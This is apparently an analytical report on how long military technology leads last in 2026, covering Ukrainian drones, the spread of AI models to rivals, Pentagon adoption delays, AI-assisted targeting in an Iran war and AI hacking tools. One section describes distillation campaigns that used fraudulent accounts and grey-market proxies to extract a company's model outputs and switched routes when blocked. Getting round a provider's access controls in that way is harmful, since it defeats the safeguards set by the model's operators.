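The Russian ships that had retreated to Novorossiysk were not safe there either, because the boats' range grew faster than Russia had expected. Jamming still works at times. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian boat that electronic warfare sent off course and that exploded in a Romanian port. (They also credit a drone boat with sinking the Moskva, which was the work of Neptune missiles.)

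Hill (2026) reports in *Ukraine Update* that Ukrainian drones stopped shipping through the Sea of Azov in July 2026. In November Ukraine brought down a span of the road bridge between Russia and Crimea, which had survived three earlier attacks. This time Ukraine spent weeks destroying nearby radars, jammers and air defences before sending waves of drones and missiles at the bridge. The wreckage blocked the shipping channel.

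Ukraine's president and security service said that on 22 November seven drone boats launched from a larger ship sank a Russian corvette, the Merkury, near Benghazi in Libya, far outside the Black Sea, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 23, 2026* (2026). A Russian blogger close to the Kremlin put the number of boats at 12 to 14. Russia still had no reliable way to protect its warships 55 months after the Moskva sank.

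### Did Ukraine's edge on land last?

In June 2026 Horowitz and colleagues argued that Ukraine was gaining ground because it fielded cheap, precise weapons faster than Russia could counter them. In February Ukraine had retaken 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometres) in five days. Its drones could now strike 30 to 100 kilometres behind the front, and some, like the American-supplied Hornet, cost less than $10,000 to make. Ukraine used them first against radars and jammers so that other drones could reach supply routes. Some roads that Russia had used since 2022 became impassable.

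The essay attributes most of the February gains to drones, but Russia lost Starlink the same month, so the two effects are hard to separate, at least for February. If the loss of Starlink were the only cause, though, Russia should have recovered as it found substitutes.

By early November 2026, Russia had gained only about 120 square kilometres that year, a thirtieth of what it took the year before, according to *Vos 120 kv. kilometrų nuo metų pradžios* (2026) on the Lithuanian news site 15min. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), published by Critical Threats, found that Russia seized 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167, its second monthly net loss in a row. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reported that Russia still had the initiative only around the town of Dobropillya, while Ukraine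 had taken it on three other parts of the front.

Sources disagree on whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. Al Jazeera, using ISW's data, reports that Russia gained a net total of less than 20 square kilometres, but Jomini of the West counted a net Russian loss in every week of the month. The two may be measuring different things. Al Jazeera also reports that Russian troops had entered 232 square kilometres, including places they did not control, and that Ukraine had liberated or cleared 214. The difference of 18 is consistent with the reported net gain, so that gain probably includes ground where a few Russian soldiers were hiding.

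President Zelenskyy claims much more, over 800 square kilometres retaken in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. That figure does not subtract the land Ukraine lost, and 800 square kilometres is still less than 1% of the land Russia occupies.

Ukraine's edge therefore lasted at least from February to early December, about ten months, and no single device explains it. It was enough to stop Russia's advance but not to drive Russia out. Ukraine also countered Russia's infiltration on foot. The retired Ukrainian colonel Konstantin Mashovets says infiltration works less well than it did because Ukraine has become better at finding the infiltrators and Russia has fewer soldiers to send.

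Russia's shortage of soldiers may matter as much as any technical lead. Ukraine's general staff estimates that 54,400 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November, each a record when announced. ISW says Russia recruits too few soldiers to replace its losses. But the two explanations overlap, since drones cause most of the casualties.

Jomini of the West found that Ukraine took no ground in the last week of November, after three weeks of gains, but thinks it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas is spent. The ground was starting to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* that Russia was using more fixed-wing drones near Lyman and still sending in groups of two to four soldiers, and that ISW expected a winter push.

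## How AI software reaches rival forces, and how slowly forces adopt it, 2023-2026

Ukraine copied Russia's fibre-optic drone within a week but took about a year to make the fibre in quantity. AI software spreads more easily because a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and developers have already put many models online. A force must still fit the model into its equipment, test it and train people to use it, which usually takes far longer than copying the file.

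### Five routes to a rival

The cheapest way for rivals to get AI methods is from published research. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain, notes in his Modern War Institute essay on AI advantages that the main public archive received about 12,500 AI papers in 2021 and nearly 45,000 in 2025. His best example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek combined methods from Western research and came close to the best American systems with far less computing power. Nearly all of R1's roughly two hundred authors had studied at Chinese universities. The published papers provided methods, but not the data, chips or engineers DeepSeek needed to apply them.

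Open-weight models give a rival much more, because anyone who has a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, can run the model and change it. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science had adapted an early version of the American company Meta's Llama model to process intelligence and answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not take back the weights. The researchers got a working language model for free but had to supply the military material themselves, and they used only about 100,000 dialogue records. Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was.

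In distillation, a company sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (ClawBeat, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba.

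In a joint advisory that month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six Chinese firms and said the government in Beijing was probably aware of what they did. The firms allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and used grey-market proxies to hide where their questions came from. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another. The agencies also say DeepSeek used distillation to train R1, so that model did not come from published research alone.

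Distillation copies skills such as reasoning and programming, but not the model's weights. If an average exchange contains 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens. Large models learn from more than ten trillion, so distillation would supply less than 2% of the training material, though it may be the most useful part. The agencies call distillation the core of these firms' strategy, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses.

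Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model at once. In the best-known loss of weights, Meta's first LLaMA model was leaked online in March 2023, rather than stolen by a foreign state. Within weeks, outside programmers had made versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on smaller computers. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights, which take up 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. Compressed to half a byte each, with some loss of accuracy, they take up 33 gigabytes and fit on a memory card. But a leaked or stolen model does not come with its training data, its later versions or the people who know how to improve it.

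The remaining route is trade in commercial chips and parts. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, reports that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have contained Jetson modules, small computers made by the American company Nvidia to run AI on machines such as robots. Russia gets them through the grey market. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, describes their use in the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition that costs $30,000 to $35,000. Russia claimed in 2024 that 77.7% of Lancets hit their targets. Even if the true rate were half that, a hit would cost at most about $90,000, and many of the targets cost millions.

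Smuggled modules do not come with software that can recognise a Ukrainian howitzer, so Russia had to develop or obtain that separately. The supply of modules is also unreliable. Ruzic writes that interrupted deliveries have forced Russia to constantly find workarounds and have lowered the Lancet's quality.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best models of any kind. For January to May 2026, it put the average at four months. For each day in that period, the group took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been clearly better. This method treats close scores as a match. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the older model, the lag grows to six months.

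*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure for the lag of open-weight models. On 3 December 2026 the best one was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

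Other estimates cover particular skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open models lag by about 4.4 months in the length of the tasks they can complete. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a somewhat longer lag, and Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites a range from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Estimate | Date or period | Ability | Lag |
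|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| UK AI Security Institute, cited by Commey | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Barry | 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General | 93 days |

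The last row is not evidence that the lag has recently shrunk, because Raschka used a different index from Epoch AI and measured a single day shortly after a strong release. The UK institute does report that the lag in hacking has narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025.

Most of these figures probably understate the true lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public tests. Small differences in reliability can also matter a great deal in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes fifty steps without an error in 61% of attempts, compared with 8% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

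Leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after the release, the company was ahead for seven months. A government that works closely with the company might benefit for all seven.

The best open-weight models are also Chinese, so an American unit that wanted the most capable model it could run on its own computers would have to download a Chinese one. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading proprietary model.

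### Computing power, and what fits on a drone

A rival that downloads a model does not get the data centre that trained it. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which is in the United States. That estimate compares only two sites, but Dotterrer counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and roughly 400 in China, and puts spending by the largest American AI companies at five times that of their Chinese counterparts.

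Dotterrer thinks the American lead is less secure than it looks. In December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. At the time, 18 of the world's 20 largest clusters mainly used chips of that generation. China also has more than twice the electricity-generating capacity of the United States.

By Dotterrer's figures, better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power could match the leader's work about two years and five months later. The measured lag is much shorter, perhaps because companies did not train today's models at the largest sites and because Chinese developers learn from published research and distillation. The lag could grow if American companies start training single models at those sites.

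None of this stops a rival from putting AI on a small drone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a 2025 estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10-20% to 70-80%, although the strikes are still imprecise. If a drone costs $500 and 15% get through without the module, a force spends about $3,300 for each one that reaches its target. With the module and 75% getting through, it spends about $1,070. The module would therefore be worth buying even at several times its price.

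Small drones can't carry enough computing power and batteries for much more than this. The best object-recognition models that run on such hardware perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Reasoning models might help a drone tell a working tank from a wreck, or a soldier from a civilian, but they run far too slowly on this hardware. The head of The Fourth Law said in January 2026 that people had "overstated" how advanced drone swarms were, and every group of drones still has at least one pilot.

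Command posts have more options. Two models that OpenAI published in 2025 could run in a vehicle, since the smaller needs only 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. But an armed group could download Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-weight predecessor of the current leading open-weight model, and still lack the hardware to run it, because Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors.

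### Eight obstacles to American drones

In 2023 the Pentagon started the Replicator programme to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, fewer than Ukraine uses in three hours. Most were Switchblades, loitering munitions that cost about $100,000 each and had already performed poorly in Ukraine.

Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, sorts the causes of such delays into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration and oversight. The technical problems are mostly the limits of small drones described above. The other seven would slow adoption even if the software worked perfectly.

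Steckler's example of the role of culture comes partly from his own experience. In Iraq in 2006, pairing helicopters with drones raised a brigade's mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%, according to its commander. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this by pairing Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they went to war. But the Army rewarded officers who persisted and reported success, so the pairing lasted until 2025. In 2021 the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

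Bureaucracy caused many of Replicator's problems. The programme had no budget of its own and had to use the armed services' money and existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones. For one of them, the Switchblade, one office managed the airframe and another the warhead. The Pentagon has since put each family of weapons under a single executive, but this may not prevent delays. The F-35 fighter programme has had a central office since 2001 and still ran more than a decade late.

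Politics also slows the replacement of older systems. For over a decade the Air Force has wanted to replace the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, with one better able to withstand jamming, but Congress has repeatedly refused. Companies can also withdraw from military projects, as Google did from Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested.

The industrial problem is mainly cost. American rules keep Chinese components out of weapons, and one manufacturer says this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". American labour also costs more. A Ukrainian electronics company told Steckler it pays workers an average of $500 a month, about a tenth of what comparable Americans earn. In the first round of a Pentagon drone competition worth over $1 billion, a Ukrainian cable-guided drone came first by more than ten points out of 100.

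Testing delays weapons, but weapons that skip it can fail in combat. The Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the Fire Scout, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. By 2024 it had decided to retire the aircraft. The Pentagon fielded the Switchblade drone fairly quickly but had not tested it enough against jamming, so it performed poorly in Ukraine. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74%, which may get weapons to units faster but makes failures like the Switchblade's more likely.

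To integrate a new tool, forces must teach units to use and trust it. During the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The US Army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. The Army also trains officers in AI, but Dotterrer reports that they are less likely to be promoted than other officers, because their studies conflict with the posts they need to advance.

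Oversight is the last of the eight. Helicopter pilots recall waiting about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. A drone that finds a target in seconds would have to wait just as long under the same rules. Steckler would keep this delay in most cases, because he thinks a human commander should stay accountable for the use of force.

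He expects a major war to remove the political and bureaucratic obstacles quickly, as happened after Pearl Harbor. But the United States still could not immediately replace the batteries and rare earth minerals it now gets from China, or retrain a whole army.

The American military sometimes adopts weapons quickly. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat less than a year later. This suggests that the obstacles cause the most delay for weapons that pass through several offices or require units to change how they fight.

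### China's permanent channels and Ukraine's workshops

China tries to avoid some of these delays through military-civil fusion, a policy of moving commercial technology into the armed forces through permanent channels. The army can buy a commercial technique, experiment with it and then order more. The state also sets joint AI standards for civilian and military users. Dotterrer believes this policy is China's main advantage, since by most measures China does not produce better AI than the United States.

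There is little evidence that the policy works quickly. Ruzic acknowledges that Chinese procurement is opaque and that he had to use official texts and exercises to infer how it works. In March 2026, for instance, a group of autonomous boats practised patrolling and interception off Zhuhai. The exercise shows that China has such boats, but not how long it took to field them or how they would cope with an enemy's jamming. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its procurement system has not been tested in the way that Russia's and Ukraine's have.

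Ukraine's adoption of new technology is much easier to observe. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system. It can now do so in as little as two weeks. Charities such as Come Back Alive raise money for a particular need within days, and the government programme Brave1 helps new technology reach the front within weeks. Programmers work close to the units and send them updates during the fighting. Many products fail, but they are cheap, and one soldier told Steckler that soldiers simply stop using those that go bad.

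Fast approval has not replaced people. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform the autonomous systems available.

Ruzic argues that shortages made Russia adapt faster than richer Western forces by pushing it towards cheap weapons and quick changes. But Russia's speed may also be explained by the large war it was fighting. Ruzic accepts that other countries could not reproduce Ukraine's system without such a war. Western companies can still learn from the war without fighting in it. In July 2025, Ukraine began inviting foreign manufacturers to test their weapons at the front.

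### Does the fastest adopter have the advantage?

Dotterrer concludes that "tempo is what determines advantage in the AI era". He thinks ideas now spread so quickly that the side that fields them first will win, even if another side discovered them.

A simple calculation shows when this should be true. Suppose an American company releases a model, and a rival can download an equivalent 93 days later. The length of the American lead in the field is then

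93 days + the rival's adoption time − the American adoption time.

The Pentagon has ordered its forces to integrate commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If both sides take 30 days, the American lead is 93 days, the lag between their models. If the Americans take a year and the rival still takes 30 days, the rival fields the capability 242 days before the Americans do. The force that adopts faster therefore leads whenever the difference in adoption times exceeds the lag between the models. A difference of a few months is now enough, and Replicator had not met its target after two years.

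Cable-guided drones also support Dotterrer's argument. Ukraine's engineers knew how to build them, but senior Ukrainian leaders at first doubted such a low-tech weapon, so Russia kept an early advantage.

The claim is weaker for tools that need large data centres. A rival that can't run the largest models can't benefit from adopting them faster, and the lag behind a government with access to unreleased models is more than 93 days. Fast adoption can also put a bad weapon into service sooner, as happened with the Switchblade. When both sides adapt quickly, as Russia and Ukraine do, neither gains much from speed alone. Dotterrer counts computing power and skilled people among the things that make a force fast, so his argument is partly about resources.

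### Whom does withholding a model delay?

A government that wants a longer lead could ask companies not to publish their models' weights. Commey's mathematical model of this policy divides those affected into three groups: sophisticated adversaries, such as a foreign state agency; defenders, such as the many organisations that maintain and protect software; and opportunists with few resources. Withholding weights delays only those who have no other way to get a similar AI model.

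In the model, members of each group find a substitute at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Commey's main example uses rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. Publishing the weights immediately would raise both figures to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

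The result reverses if the defenders are faster. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 82 points for adversaries and 22 for defenders. Opportunists gain the most from publication in either case, because they have hardly any other source. Commey therefore does not conclude that companies should always publish.

A compromise is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This works only if they put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and have τ years before publication, the chance that they succeed is

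μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If adversaries need three months on average, about the current lag of open-weight models, λ is 4. Defenders who need an average of two years to deploy then have an 11% chance of succeeding within a one-year head start, while those who need about five months have a 38% chance. A head start is therefore little use to organisations that adopt new tools as slowly as the Pentagon adopted drones.

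Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with built-in safeguards was best in 43.6% of the combinations, followed by a head start for defenders (31.3%), permanent control (18.3%) and publication with minimal restrictions (6.8%). These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for the assumptions. Permanent control was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

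The model also assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, that the groups find substitutes independently of one another, and that sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguards. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a new open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. The groups then differ in whether they have the computers to run it and how quickly they can put it to use. Nobody has measured these differences well for either attackers or defenders.

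## The 2026 war with Iran

The Pentagon needed two years to field a few hundred cheap drones, but it had widely adopted AI-assisted targeting by the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Their opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior commanders. The bombing continued for 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. Iran could not match the American air force or its targeting software.

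### How the Maven system works

The company Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the programme for analysing drone video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works. The software first puts data from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East used 179 data sources. Image-recognition models then search the pictures and draw a yellow box around each possible target for an analyst to check.

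When an officer selects a target, the software ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it, using the time each needs, its distance and its fuel. The officer orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

Commanders could also ask a large language model, Anthropic's Claude, for a list of radar stations or missile batteries ranked by importance. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that after a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that planners used AI to build strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons for an attack. Scharre writes in Foreign Affairs that aircraft often received new targets in mid-flight, which is probably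 where the speed mattered most.

The Pentagon depended on one supplier, Anthropic, for the language models. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A Pentagon official admitted that replacing Claude on classified networks was not easy.

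### What is known about its effect

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But planners can spend weeks preparing for the first day of a war, so that number is weak evidence of how fast Maven finds new targets. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages about 340 a day.

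The clearest measurement comes from US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers how quickly a force can choose targets, but not whether hitting them wins a war.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in Iran, but the Pentagon released usage figures. On the busiest day, the system processed about 20 billion tokens, and peak daily use rose 45-fold, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Those figures don't measure results. Outsiders don't know how many of the 13,000 targets Maven found, how many it got wrong, or how many targets American forces would have struck without it. The supply of aircraft, tankers and bombs also limited the pace of strikes.

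The worst known error came on the first day, when an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed over 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence maps did not show that it had become a school. Officials blamed human error, and it is unclear whether AI played any part. Faster targeting does not correct outdated maps, and it leaves people less time to notice the errors in them.

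### The results after 39 days

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| American strikes | More than 13,000 |
| Iranian launches at countries in the region | Over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones |
| Crewed American aircraft hit by Iranian fire | At least 9, of which 6 were on the ground |
| American ground radars | Several hit |
| Patriot interceptors used | 1,060 to 1,430 of about 2,330 |
| Iranian missiles left | About 70% (estimate from May) |
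| Iranian government | Still in power |
| Strait of Hormuz | Still under Iranian control in June |

The aircraft figure comes from the list in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Iranian fire brought down one F-15E fighter and one A-10 attack aircraft and damaged an F-35 over Iran or on missions there. That is a very low loss rate for 13,000 strikes. Iran did more damage at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, where it hit five refueling tankers and an E-3, a radar aircraft that cost about $300 million. The United States has only 15 other E-3s, and their replacements are years away.

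In May the research service counted a larger total of 42 aircraft lost or damaged, according to Army Times (2026), and by October it counted 81. The October list covers later fighting and includes 49 drones, 45 of them Reapers. It also includes accidents, aircraft that American forces destroyed to prevent their capture, and three F-15Es lost to friendly fire over Kuwait. Friendly fire has destroyed more American fighters in this war than Iran has, counting an F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the US military's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft.

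### Missiles in tunnels

Estimates of the bombing's damage to Iran's missiles changed a great deal within weeks. In April American officials thought about half the stockpile was gone, according to Kyiv Post's *US Intelligence*. The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026) reports that by May intelligence agencies believed Iran still had roughly 70% of its missiles and mobile launchers and had regained access to about 90% of its underground sites. Trump said 18 or 19% of the missiles remained.

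Iran probably recovered mainly because of how the United States attacked its tunnels. The United States had too few bunker-busting bombs, so planners often chose to seal the entrances, according to The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*. A sealed tunnel can be used again once someone digs it open. Krepinevich predicted in 1992 that opponents would respond to precision weapons with tunnels.

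Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, disputed the May reports. He told Congress that the campaign had damaged or destroyed more than 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry, according to NTD's *CENTCOM Commander Says Reports Iran Has Regained Access to Missile Sites Are* (2026). The reports and Cooper's figure could both be true, since a country can lose its factories and still have the missiles it has already built.

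The 70% figure also implies a large starting stock. If Iran fired 2,200 missiles, assembled no new ones during the war and still had 70% of its stock, it must have started with at least 2,200 ÷ 0.3, or about 7,300, even if the bombing destroyed none. Wartime assembly would lower that minimum somewhat. If Iran started with fewer missiles than even the lower minimum, one of the figures is wrong or they cover different kinds of missile.

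### What it costs to shoot down a drone

A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. Estimates for an Iranian Shahed drone range from $7,000 to $50,000, and Scharre mainly uses $35,000. The United States also has Merops, a small interceptor drone that costs about $15,000. The table shows each interceptor's price as a multiple of the Shahed's.

| Price of the Shahed | Patriot | Merops |
|---|---|---|
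| $7,000 | 571 times | 2.1 times |
| $35,000 | 114 times | 0.43 times |
| $50,000 | 80 times | 0.3 times |

At $35,000 each, Iran's 4,400 drones cost about $154 million. Firing one Patriot at each drone would have cost $17.6 billion and required almost twice as many Patriots as the United States owned. Firing two Merops interceptors at each would have cost $132 million, less than the drones. But if a Shahed costs only $7,000, a single Merops costs more than the drone it is fired at.

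As in the Red Sea, these ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. If a drone is heading for a $300 million radar aircraft, a $4 million interceptor is worth firing as long as the drone has more than a 1.3% chance of destroying the aircraft. The defenders also used Patriots heavily against ballistic missiles, and Merops cannot replace them in that role. Nobody has published how many Patriots the defenders fired at drones.

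The burden of a cost ratio also depends on each country's wealth. The American economy is very roughly 80 times the size of Iran's, so a cost ratio of 80 to 1 would burden the two about equally. The Patriots used in the 39 days cost between $4.2 billion and $5.7 billion, which the United States can afford. That was a small part of the cost of the whole war, which CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimated in June at roughly $40 billion.

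However, it can't buy the missiles quickly. The New Arab reports that the defenders fired 1,300 or more Patriots, which is over two years' production at the 2025 rate. Factories made fewer than two a day at that rate, and the defenders fired 27 to 37 a day, at least 15 times as many.

By late July the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its pre-war stock, according to CSIS estimates reported in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes (Korte, 2026). It also had 234 to 278 of its 452 interceptors for THAAD, a system that stops ballistic missiles at greater heights, which implies it had used 38 to 48% of them. An earlier CSIS estimate, repeated in Newsroom America's *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026), was that it had used 190 to 290 out of only about 360, so the THAAD shortage now looks less severe than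 it did at first.

That same month the Army gave the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, a seven-year contract for Patriots worth about $58 billion. Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that stocks of Patriots, THAAD interceptors and Tomahawk cruise missiles will still take three years or more to recover. Trump said in September that the country had more munitions than it could ever use, while the Pentagon's inspector general reported "strategic inventory shortfalls", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran*. *The American Military's Center of Gravity*, by POGO, a group that monitors government spending, suggests that both were partly right, because the United States had enough munitions for this campaign but needs four to seven years to replace what it used. The United States would need the same interceptors in a war with China.

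### The Strait of Hormuz since June

About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war. Iran responded to the bombing by attacking ships there, and on 13 April the United States began blockading Iranian ports. In June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. The United States lifted its blockade on 18 June, and the strait briefly reopened.

The agreement lasted less than a month. Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over* that by 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over. The blockade resumed within days, and by mid-August traffic was again close to a standstill.

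The United States and its partners then found a way around the Iranian threat, using small tankers that cross the strait with their tracking systems switched off and pass their oil to larger ships on the other side. Iran responded with more attacks. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level since Iran war* (2026) reports that a British maritime monitoring centre recorded 31 attacks in October, compared with 53 in the seven months from March to September. On 8 November Iran also struck an Omani island in the strait that has radar and satellite equipment.

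EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reports that about eight ships a day crossed the Strait of Hormuz with their trackers on in early December, 6% of the pre-war level. That figure greatly understates the traffic because it leaves out tankers that cross with their trackers off. EconoTimes also cites an estimate that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil pass through each day, which would be about half the pre-war flow. Iran can make the strait dangerous and expensive to use, but can't close it completely.

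Talks had stalled by 7 December, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far less often than in March, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

### Why the lead in the air did not settle the war

One view is that the American defence largely worked. Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, finds that interception rates were high. Park also finds that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but did not reduce American operations. The full interception rate is not public. Scharre's count of 1,700 interceptions is only about a quarter of what Iran launched, so it is probably incomplete if Park is right. The bases remained vulnerable. In September an Iranian strike on an air base in Jordan lightly damaged eight F-15s and severely damaged an A-10. Iran never stopped the American air campaign, but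 it did succeed elsewhere.

Another view is that no air campaign could have achieved the American aims. Washington wants Iran to give up its highly enriched uranium, and bombs can bury uranium but can't remove it. Killing the supreme leader did not bring down the government. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that Trump has held off from another full campaign because he is persuaded that more bombing would not change the outcome and might provoke attacks on Gulf energy plants. Air campaigns can win concessions, as in 1999, when bombing helped force Serbia out of Kosovo. But Serbia was giving up one province, while Iran's leaders were fighting for their survival, which is the imbalance Mack described.

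This explains the deadlock over uranium better than it explains Hormuz. Keeping a sea route open is a normal task for a navy and an air force, but the United States has not managed it reliably in nine months. Circumvention fits that failure best. Iran kept missiles in tunnels, hit planes on the ground and threatened merchant ships whose owners could not accept the risk, so it did not need to defeat American aircraft in the air.

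There is no sign that Iran countered Maven directly, for example by deceiving its image recognition, or built a comparable system. Scharre expects China to have language models as good as those in Maven within months, though the models are only one part of the system. Choosing targets was no longer the main difficulty against Iran, and listing tunnel entrances faster was of limited use to planners who lacked the bombs to destroy the tunnels behind them.

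## The lead in AI hacking tools, 2026

In 2026 government institutes and private firms tested successive AI models on the same simulated networks and software flaws, and published the scores. This makes it easier to measure how long a lead in hacking lasts than it is for Maven. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say how far Maven is ahead of rival systems, because its performance is secret.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put the model on general sale. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that it had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase so that they could search their own software for flaws first (Anthropic, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison thought this restriction was necessary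 (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

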